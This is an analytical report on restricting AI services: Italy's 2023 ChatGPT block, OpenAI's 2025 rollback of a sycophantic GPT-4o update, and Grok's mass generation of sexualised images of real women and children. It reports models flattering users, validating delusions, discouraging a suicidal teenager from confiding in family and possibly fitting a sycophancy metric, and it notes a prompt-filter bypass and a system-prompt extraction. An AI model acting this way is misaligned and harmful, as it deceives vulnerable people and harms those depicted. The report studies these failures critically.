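None of the first seven conditions required a new model. Two of the original faults were only partly fixed when the service resumed. A child could still get access by giving a false age, and OpenAI could not reliably correct ChatGPT's errors about people. In November 2023, OpenAI told the authority that it corrected such errors where it could and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

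The two later conditions caused more trouble. The Garante objected strongly to the newspaper campaign, and in June it judged that OpenAI's further plans for press and television were unlikely to reach enough people. For age verification, Yoti offered to estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or to check an identity document. After a short trial, OpenAI added a credit card check as another option.

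### The fine and the court ruling

The investigation took far longer than the block. The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the urgent order. That December, it announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the leak to the authority, had not shown that it chose a legal basis before it started training, had told people too little, had no system for verifying ages, and had not run the campaign required in 2023. The violations did not include false statements about people, which had been one of the grounds for the block.

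OpenAI replied that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected a mass consumer service. In its view, the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU started using ChatGPT as a service. OpenAI had reported the leak to Ireland's data protection authority within the 72-hour legal limit, and assumed that the Irish authority would inform the Italian one. The Garante held that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time and so had to notify Italy directly.

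OpenAI appealed, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority on matters that affect several countries. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante brought its charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge held that because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should have passed the whole case to Ireland.

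The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law, a point legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The court also did not decide whether the block was lawful, because the appeal did not concern the urgent order. When the Garante issued that order, OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment, and each national authority could act on its own territory.

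The Garante would now need a different power to quickly block a service run by a company that Ireland supervises. Article 66 of the GDPR lets any authority concerned take provisional measures on its own territory when people's rights need urgent protection. The measures last three months at most, and the authority must explain its reasons to the other authorities. It can ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an urgent decision to make the measures permanent. A four-week block like the one in 2023 would fit within the three-month limit.

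### Estimates of what the block cost

Because the block began without warning and in only one country, economists could study its effects by comparing changes among people or firms in Italy with changes among similar ones elsewhere over the same period. The difference is a fair estimate of the block's effect if nothing else affected only Italy at that time.

The halving of programmers' output mentioned earlier comes from a paper on GitHub users that Kreitmeir and Raschky published while the block was still in force. They later replaced it with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reaches quite different conclusions. *Beyond Code* also uses GitHub data but covers a longer period. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks at share prices.

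| Study | Sample and comparison group | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 1,786 developers in Italy, 6,407 in Austria and France | Two working days before and two after | Chance of publishing software fell by about half among developers with a stated employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear change in overall output |
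| *Beyond Code* | 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal | 16 weeks, including the whole block | Coding activity 6.4% lower during the block |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | 228 listed Italian firms, 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe | The four weeks of the block | Exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse |

The drop of a half is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It applies only to *releases*, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On a normal day, only 2.4% of these developers published one, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. With roughly 960 such developers in Italy, this is about 23 missing releases over two days, counting at most one per developer per day. The 95% range for the drop is about 9% to 91%. Broader measures of coding showed no significant change, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

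The second version covers more than four times as many developers. The estimated change in their chance of doing any productive work on a given day was slightly positive, and the 95% range excludes a fall of more than about 4%. But developers closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and other open tasks).

Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something rose by about 8% after Italy blocked ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain peaked two days into the working week and then shrank. More experienced developers closed fewer issues but otherwise changed little. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty, though they add that it may just have distracted them.

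*Beyond Code* found the opposite, with its least experienced developers losing the most productivity. It argues that a few days are too short to capture work that moves through design, coding, testing and feedback. This is reasonable, but the two papers also study different countries and use different measures, so the length of the period may not explain the whole conflict. The average developer in Italy recorded about six coding actions a week, so a 6.4% drop is roughly one fewer action every two and a half weeks. The developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block. When ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

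All the GitHub studies leave out private code, which includes much commercial work. Developers could also switch tools, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available. The models of 2023 were far worse at programming than today's, and far fewer people relied on them. None of these percentages is a good forecast of how much harm a block would cause in 2026.

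Bertomeu and colleagues classed a firm as exposed if it worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT could do more of the tasks. They left out finance because European banks were in turmoil that spring. Exposed firms in Italy did 8.7% worse than the comparison predicted. Part of that gap arose because exposed firms elsewhere in Europe did 4.7% better than unexposed ones. Within Italy, exposed firms did about 4% worse than unexposed ones, by the same estimates. Small and young firms were also hit harder, by about 7%.

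The Italian market as a whole did not fall measurably, so the 9% reflects a shift between firms rather than a national loss. Large firms also dominate the estimate because the calculation weights each firm by its market value. The exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, as they should have if investors had feared only a month without a useful tool. Investors may have expected more restrictions, or something else may have been keeping the share prices down.

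The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses instead on financial analysts. It reports that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. They issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts, and forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing than the one between share prices because both groups of analysts covered the same firms.

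### Getting round the block

Users in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than expected from that comparison, on a relative scale of 0 to 100. Searches fell back over the next three days, probably because people had found a VPN that worked.

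Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, changed less. The number of people in Italy connecting through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary connections barely changed. These figures do not measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so getting around the block was probably easier at home than at work.

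Someone who used a VPN in April 2023 was still sending personal data to OpenAI, before the new opt-outs and age screen existed.

### What the block may have prevented

Researchers have used the block to study code, share prices and forecasts. Gu and Spann (2025) used it to study how many reviews shoppers write, in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*. None of these studies measured the privacy harm that the block avoided, so it is impossible to compare its costs with its benefits, even roughly.

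The block probably prevented only modest harm during the four weeks it lasted. OpenAI had fixed the leak ten days before the order, and the block could not remove data from models already trained. It did keep some new conversations away from OpenAI and some children away from the chatbot. Most of the benefit, if there was much, came from the changes OpenAI made to return. The decision rule set out earlier leaves out this benefit because it counts only the harm prevented while the system is off.

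### Whether a full block was needed

Critics objected first to the procedure. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer quoted in an email by Benedetto (2023), pointed out that the order gave no reason why the matter was too urgent to wait for a board meeting. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and most of the faults had been present throughout. The board met OpenAI within a week of the order and could have done so before issuing it.

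In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu complained more broadly that the authority had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials", and said regulators should weigh costs and benefits beforehand. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini also criticised the loss of a work tool that other European countries still had. France, Spain and Germany announced investigations in April but left ChatGPT available.

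The Garante also had milder options. Article 58(2)(d) of the GDPR lets an authority order a company to make its data processing comply with the law by a deadline. The Garante used this power in April to impose its nine conditions. It could have imposed the same conditions in March and threatened a block if OpenAI missed the deadlines. It could also have banned only training on Italian users' chats, which would have let people keep using the service.

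Defenders of the block answered that OpenAI was using the data of millions of people without a legal basis and that ChatGPT made false statements about some of them. They argued that together these violations were serious enough to justify urgent action.

The block also seems to have put pressure on OpenAI, which offered to meet on the first working day after it began. Within four weeks the company had published the notices, added the objection forms and opt-outs, and put in an age screen. Some of these changes reached users across Europe. OpenAI was much slower to meet the conditions that could wait until service resumed, and the national media campaign ended in a fine. This difference suggests that losing the Italian market pushed OpenAI to act quickly, although a media campaign and real age verification are also harder than writing a privacy notice.

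It is less clear that dialogue would have failed. OpenAI had not made these changes before the block, but there is no sign that the Garante had asked it to. The company had drafted an assessment of its legal basis in February and updated its privacy policy on 14 March, so it may already have been working on some improvements. A deadline of 30 April backed by a credible threat might have achieved nearly as much without cutting off any users. On this evidence, the Garante had good grounds to intervene but a weak case for starting with a full block.

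### Replika and DeepSeek

An order's effect also depends on whether the provider wants to stay in the country. In February 2023, two months before the ChatGPT block, the Garante used the same kind of order against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The authority was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable users. The order worked because Replika's American developer, Luka, controlled the service and complied by blocking access from Italy. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

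The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a chatbot that became very popular in January 2025. The Garante sent the company questions on 28 January, this time giving it a chance to answer before issuing an order. DeepSeek responded differently, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the chatbot through its website.

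A regulator has little leverage over a company that has no office, staff or assets within reach and denies that the law applies. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so even if it had complied, Italians could have kept using the model without the company. Their data would then not have gone to DeepSeek, which would have met the Garante's main concern. An order against DeepSeek alone would have achieved much less for an authority worried about the model's output.

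## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025

OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of ChatGPT in April 2025 without an order from a regulator. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April, and began rolling it back on Monday because the update made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them far too readily. The rollback quickly ended this fault, which any user could see. It did little about a related harm, to people who became delusional or suicidal during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, which came to light much more slowly.

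### How training can produce flattery

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of a model that accepts "18 - 12 = 5" just because the user believes it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model released in the April update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as giving empty praise.

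OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

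Changing the weight of each signal can change which answer the training favours. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4, and the training pushes the model towards flattery.

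OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to memory and training data, had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy down. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI alone, and nobody outside the company could rerun the training to check it.

### The evidence before release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these by giving them to a small share of users and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back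 every day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought that something was off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but says that they were more concerned about tone and style and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

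OpenAI released HH to the public without testing it for sycophancy, although the company's written rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI launched the update because its test results were good, despite testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, which OpenAI had trained partly on what users liked. A sycophantic model would be expected to pass such a test, perhaps more easily than an honest one, so the result was almost no help in judging whether the model was sycophantic. The testers' unease was the only evidence directly related to the problem.

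### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Anyone could reproduce the fault in a minute, so confirming such reports did not require a statistical test. OpenAI watched user feedback and its internal data over the weekend and had decided to act by Sunday.

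Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who claimed to have extracted the original prompt said it included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". A new prompt takes effect quickly, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that changing the prompt affects a model's behaviour less than further training does. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users therefore had the update for up to five days, with a partial fix for the last two.

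OpenAI set no conditions for bringing HH back. It abandoned that version and promised to change how it would approve later ones.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week of the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer users a choice of personalities. It made most of its other commitments in a longer post on 2 May. Some evidence on whether OpenAI kept its commitments comes from later announcements quoted by Dataconomy and in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum.

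| Promise | Evidence from later in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before each launch | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, its next main model, in August |
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch | OpenAI stated that GPT-5's new personalities all met its internal sycophancy standard |
| Give testers' judgement more weight | Published scores can't show this |
| Offer an optional "alpha" trial to interested users | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", which makes it hard to check |
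| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | OpenAI announced a "warmer" GPT-5 and said that sycophancy had not risen, but the quoted notice lists no limitations |
| Let users choose a personality | Users could choose from several by the autumn |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight | Unclear: in October, ChatGPT's head circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year |

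The test for sycophancy is the best-documented change. On conversations chosen to resemble real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In an early trial, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to do well on OpenAI's particular measure.

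The new test also missed the most serious consequences. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for conversations with users showing signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI ran these tests on the August version of GPT-5 only after releasing it, because neither had existed before then. That version gave acceptable answers 51% of the time on dependence and 27% on mental health. An update in October raised the scores to 98% and 93%. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models had handled badly, so the low scores do not represent ordinary conversations, but they show that a model can pass a test for flattery and still respond badly to someone who is losing touch with reality.

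### Why a rollback costs less than a suspension

After a rollback, people still have the product and lose only the latest improvements. They have no reason to move to a competitor, and the operator does not have to restart anything. In the earlier illustration, a real fault did 100 units of harm a day and a suspension did 10. Suppose a rollback does 1. If the older version is free of the fault, a rollback is worthwhile whenever the probability that the fault is real exceeds 1%. It is also always better than a suspension, which prevents the same harm but does ten times as much harm itself.

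This advantage is smaller if the older version has some of the same fault. If 60% of the harm continues after the rollback, the rollback's expected gain is 40*p* − 1. Suspension's expected gain is 100*p* − 10, so suspension is better when *p* exceeds 0.15.

The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored, called GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that it wanted to keep. The scores for GPT-5 suggest that a good deal of sycophancy remained after the rollback. If GPT-5 cut it by 69% to 75%, the GPT-4o of that summer was sycophantic three to four times as often as GPT-5. OpenAI's posts give no score for HH, the withdrawn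 update, so outsiders can't work out what share of the problem the rollback removed.

### Harm that took months to appear

In March 2025, before OpenAI released HH to the public, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

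That month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published research on users' well-being, including a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not establish that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or unwell people may use it more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and that the idea made no progress for months. Under the decision rule, weak evidence is enough to justify a measure with few drawbacks, such as a reminder to take a break.

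By November 2025, the two reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and killed himself in April. According to the reporters' article, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, four months after the rollback.

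Ordinary user trials are badly suited to finding this kind of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose an update raised that to 0.084%, an increase of a fifth. OpenAI would need about 600,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the signs would have to appear during the trial.

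ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a trial of 1.2 million people was feasible. But OpenAI would first have had to decide to count signs of distress, and it counted how often people returned instead. A person becoming delusional may return many times a day, so some of the harm would look like success on that measure.

Automatic counting can also produce many false alarms when few users are affected. Suppose a classifier identifies 99% of the affected users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With 0.07% of users affected, it would produce about 14 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and also uses tests built from difficult conversations.

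### What the lawsuits allege

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that the company released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (2025). OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

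*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. By 1 December, California courts were handling 33 private suits against OpenAI together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

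These are allegations, and the number of suits does not show the rate of harm, nor does any other raw count of reports. Some of the people might have had a crisis even without ChatGPT. Raine's conversations about suicide began before the April update, so the update cannot have started them, though an earlier version of GPT-4o may have contributed.

The evidence about the model's answers is stronger. Clinicians working with OpenAI found that, in difficult conversations, the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. In a separate comparison, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, but that it still missed harmful patterns that developed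 over many exchanges. So GPT-4o very probably handled vulnerable people worse than a model OpenAI could build a few months later, though how many people this injured is unknown.

### When users don't want the old model to go

Few users had time to grow attached to HH, the withdrawn update. By contrast, GPT-4o as a whole had been available for more than a year when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

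In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the protest hashtag #Keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called the loss "without prior notice" a huge blow. Many posts objected mainly to having no choice. The posts are evidence of why some people were upset, but they came from only 381 accounts and can't be used to estimate how many were. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered about 57,000 posts and also found complaints about short notice and how quickly models were retired.

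Some people were severely distressed. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and had "cried all morning". But attachment is also one of the harms at issue. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Their protests are therefore poor evidence that the model was good for them. Their grief is still a harm of removing it, and that harm grows the longer a faulty model stays in use.

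Restoring GPT-4o also had a drawback. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Paying users who switched back lost that improvement, and those most attached to GPT-4o were probably among the most likely to switch.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had gained the warmth people missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not present the removal as a safety measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. By other accounts, ChatGPT had several times as many daily users, so the number still choosing GPT-4o was probably higher.

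A few of the users most attached to GPT-4o rebuilt their companion through OpenAI's API, which lets developers connect their own software to its models and still offered GPT-4o. A home-made version probably lacks protections that OpenAI added to the ChatGPT app, such as reminders to take a break. If so, removing the model from ChatGPT left them with less protection than before.

OpenAI was already using a narrower measure. In 2025, it announced that it would pass conversations showing signs of acute distress to a safer model, whichever model the user had chosen. This lets people keep using GPT-4o for fiction or brainstorming and protects them when a conversation becomes dangerous. It works only if OpenAI recognises the danger, and OpenAI concedes that the signs can be subtle, spread across many messages or hidden in ordinary conversation.

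## Restricting Grok's image editing in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Around New Year 2026, X users used Grok to make millions of sexualised images. Many were altered photos of real women, and some showed children. X restricted Grok's image editing in stages, three countries blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations that still had no outcome in early December 2026. Because the images appeared in public posts, outsiders could start counting them within days, whereas ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users had taken months to become known.

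### How the images spread

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. On X, a user could also mention Grok's public account in a reply to somebody's photo and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted publicly. Requests to undress people grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the European research group AI Forensics.

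Musk then announced a feature for editing any image on X with one click, and use rose sharply on 29 December. It rose sharply again on 31 December, when he shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

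Newswav (2026) reported that Musk appeared to blame "adversarial hacking". That can't explain most of the images, because AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Other companies' image tools were far less visibly abused, and *Grok'd*, by the research group CIR, takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards work. ChatGPT, for example, filters unsafe prompts before it makes an image. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

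### Counting the images

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit. The centre took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

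The 65% estimate comes from 20,000 random images, so its margin of sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 82 to 123, which corresponds to 19,000 to 28,000 images in total.

The definition matters more, because the centre counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the 3 million includes some fairly innocuous pictures. The centre did not look at the prompts or the original photos, and says it cannot tell how many images were made without the consent of the person shown. Three other counts used different definitions.

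| Count | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53%, of which 81% showed women |
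| Trinity College Dublin researcher | About 500 posts | Requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors | Nearly three quarters |

The counts are closer than they seem. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found women in minimal attire in about 43% of all images in a sample collected for AI Forensics (81% of 53%), close to the newspaper's 41%. This agreement is useful because the centre has been in a legal dispute with X since 2023, when Musk sued it over its research. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending.

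The number of images made without consent is less certain. The Trinity College figure reported by The Guardian suggests a high share, but it comes from a small sample. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person without their consent, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

Estimates of the number of sexualised images of children differ by a factor of three. Bouchaud identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. If the same share applied to all 4.6 million images, there would be about 7,000. But the sample was not random and mostly predates the peak, and the count leaves out boys and other kinds of sexualised image.

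Later accounts dropped these qualifications. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the incident monitor described earlier, calls all 3 million images nonconsensual. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although the centre gave 23,000 as its central estimate and used a broader category. Neither change affects the case for acting quickly, but a regulator who judged the incident's severity from the OECD entry would be relying on a claim that the original researchers did not make.

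This kind of count is possible only when outputs are public. Nobody outside xAI can sample what people make privately in Grok's app. Research is difficult even on X. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's study of such images.

### What X restricted, and when

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 December | Grok's account posts an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16 |
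| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | The European Commission tells X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's image-making on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
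| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that nobody may use Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothes, and that it will block similar new images in countries where they are illegal |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

X therefore took eight or nine days from the jump on 31 December to restrict anything, and two weeks to announce a restriction aimed at the harmful edits. At the average rate for the period, Grok produced another 200,000 to 270,000 sexualised images for each day of delay. The delay also benefited traffic, and on 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

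The subscriber limit reduced the number of images but left the editing function unchanged for anyone willing to pay. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If they made as many as before, the limit eliminated about 78% of the images, including harmless ones.

The second restriction was better targeted. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Combined with the assumed drop in volume, this would mean about 96% fewer such images on X. X apparently began blocking the requests before it announced the change, since *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reported refusals to both free and paying users that afternoon.

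The restrictions still left gaps. Conger and colleagues observed that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users had got round an earlier filter on sexual fluids by asking for "doughnut glaze", according to The Media Leader. The country-based block depended on the user's location rather than the victim's, so in principle a subscriber in a country where such images were legal could still make one of a woman in a country where they were not.

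The largest gap was Grok's own website and app, which the January restrictions did not cover. They could produce images of full nudity and sexual acts, much more explicit than those that had appeared on X. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images made there of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported the images to the French authorities. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on the website in June, and that guides to getting round the safeguards were circulating openly.

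Restricting a function also does not remove images that people have already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Three national blocks

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines went further and blocked access to the chatbot. Indonesia did so ten days after the surge of 31 December and Malaysia a day later, both before X had stopped the harmful edits. The Philippines did so two days after X announced that it had stopped them.

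All three blocks were short. The Philippines restored access after about a week, once xAI had promised to change its image tools. Malaysia did so on 23 January, after its regulator said that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it would take. The Indonesian government said it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

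These terms relied heavily on the company's own assurances. AI Forensics' results from the same weeks showed that the safeguards on X did not extend to the standalone service. Under a stricter condition, the regulator would have sent a fixed set of test requests to every version of Grok and repeated the test after access returned.

A national block also protects people unevenly. It makes it harder for someone in Jakarta to undress a classmate in a photo, but doesn't stop a stranger abroad from doing the same. Users inside the country can get around the block with a VPN, as many Italians seem to have done when ChatGPT was unavailable there. The block also removes the chatbot's ordinary functions for everyone in the country. In Bouchaud's sample of posts mentioning Grok, at least a quarter were image requests, and many of the others asked it questions.

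### Ofcom and the European Commission

Ofcom moved quickly at first. It wrote to X on 5 January, X answered by the deadline, and Ofcom opened an investigation three days later (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, took proper steps to keep people in Britain from seeing it, and removed it promptly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

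Ofcom cannot shut off a service itself, so it has to ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it. The court can make an interim order before the investigation ends, but Ofcom must first show that the company is probably breaking the law. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's director of online safety wrote that an interim order takes nearly as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). The letter suggests letting Ofcom require urgent action from a company directly. With that power, Ofcom might have ordered X to switch off image editing in the first week of January.

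The Online Safety Act also leaves a gap, because it covers content that users share with each other, search results and pornography, but not everything a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could investigate X, where safeguards had improved, but could examine the standalone service only over age checks for pornography.

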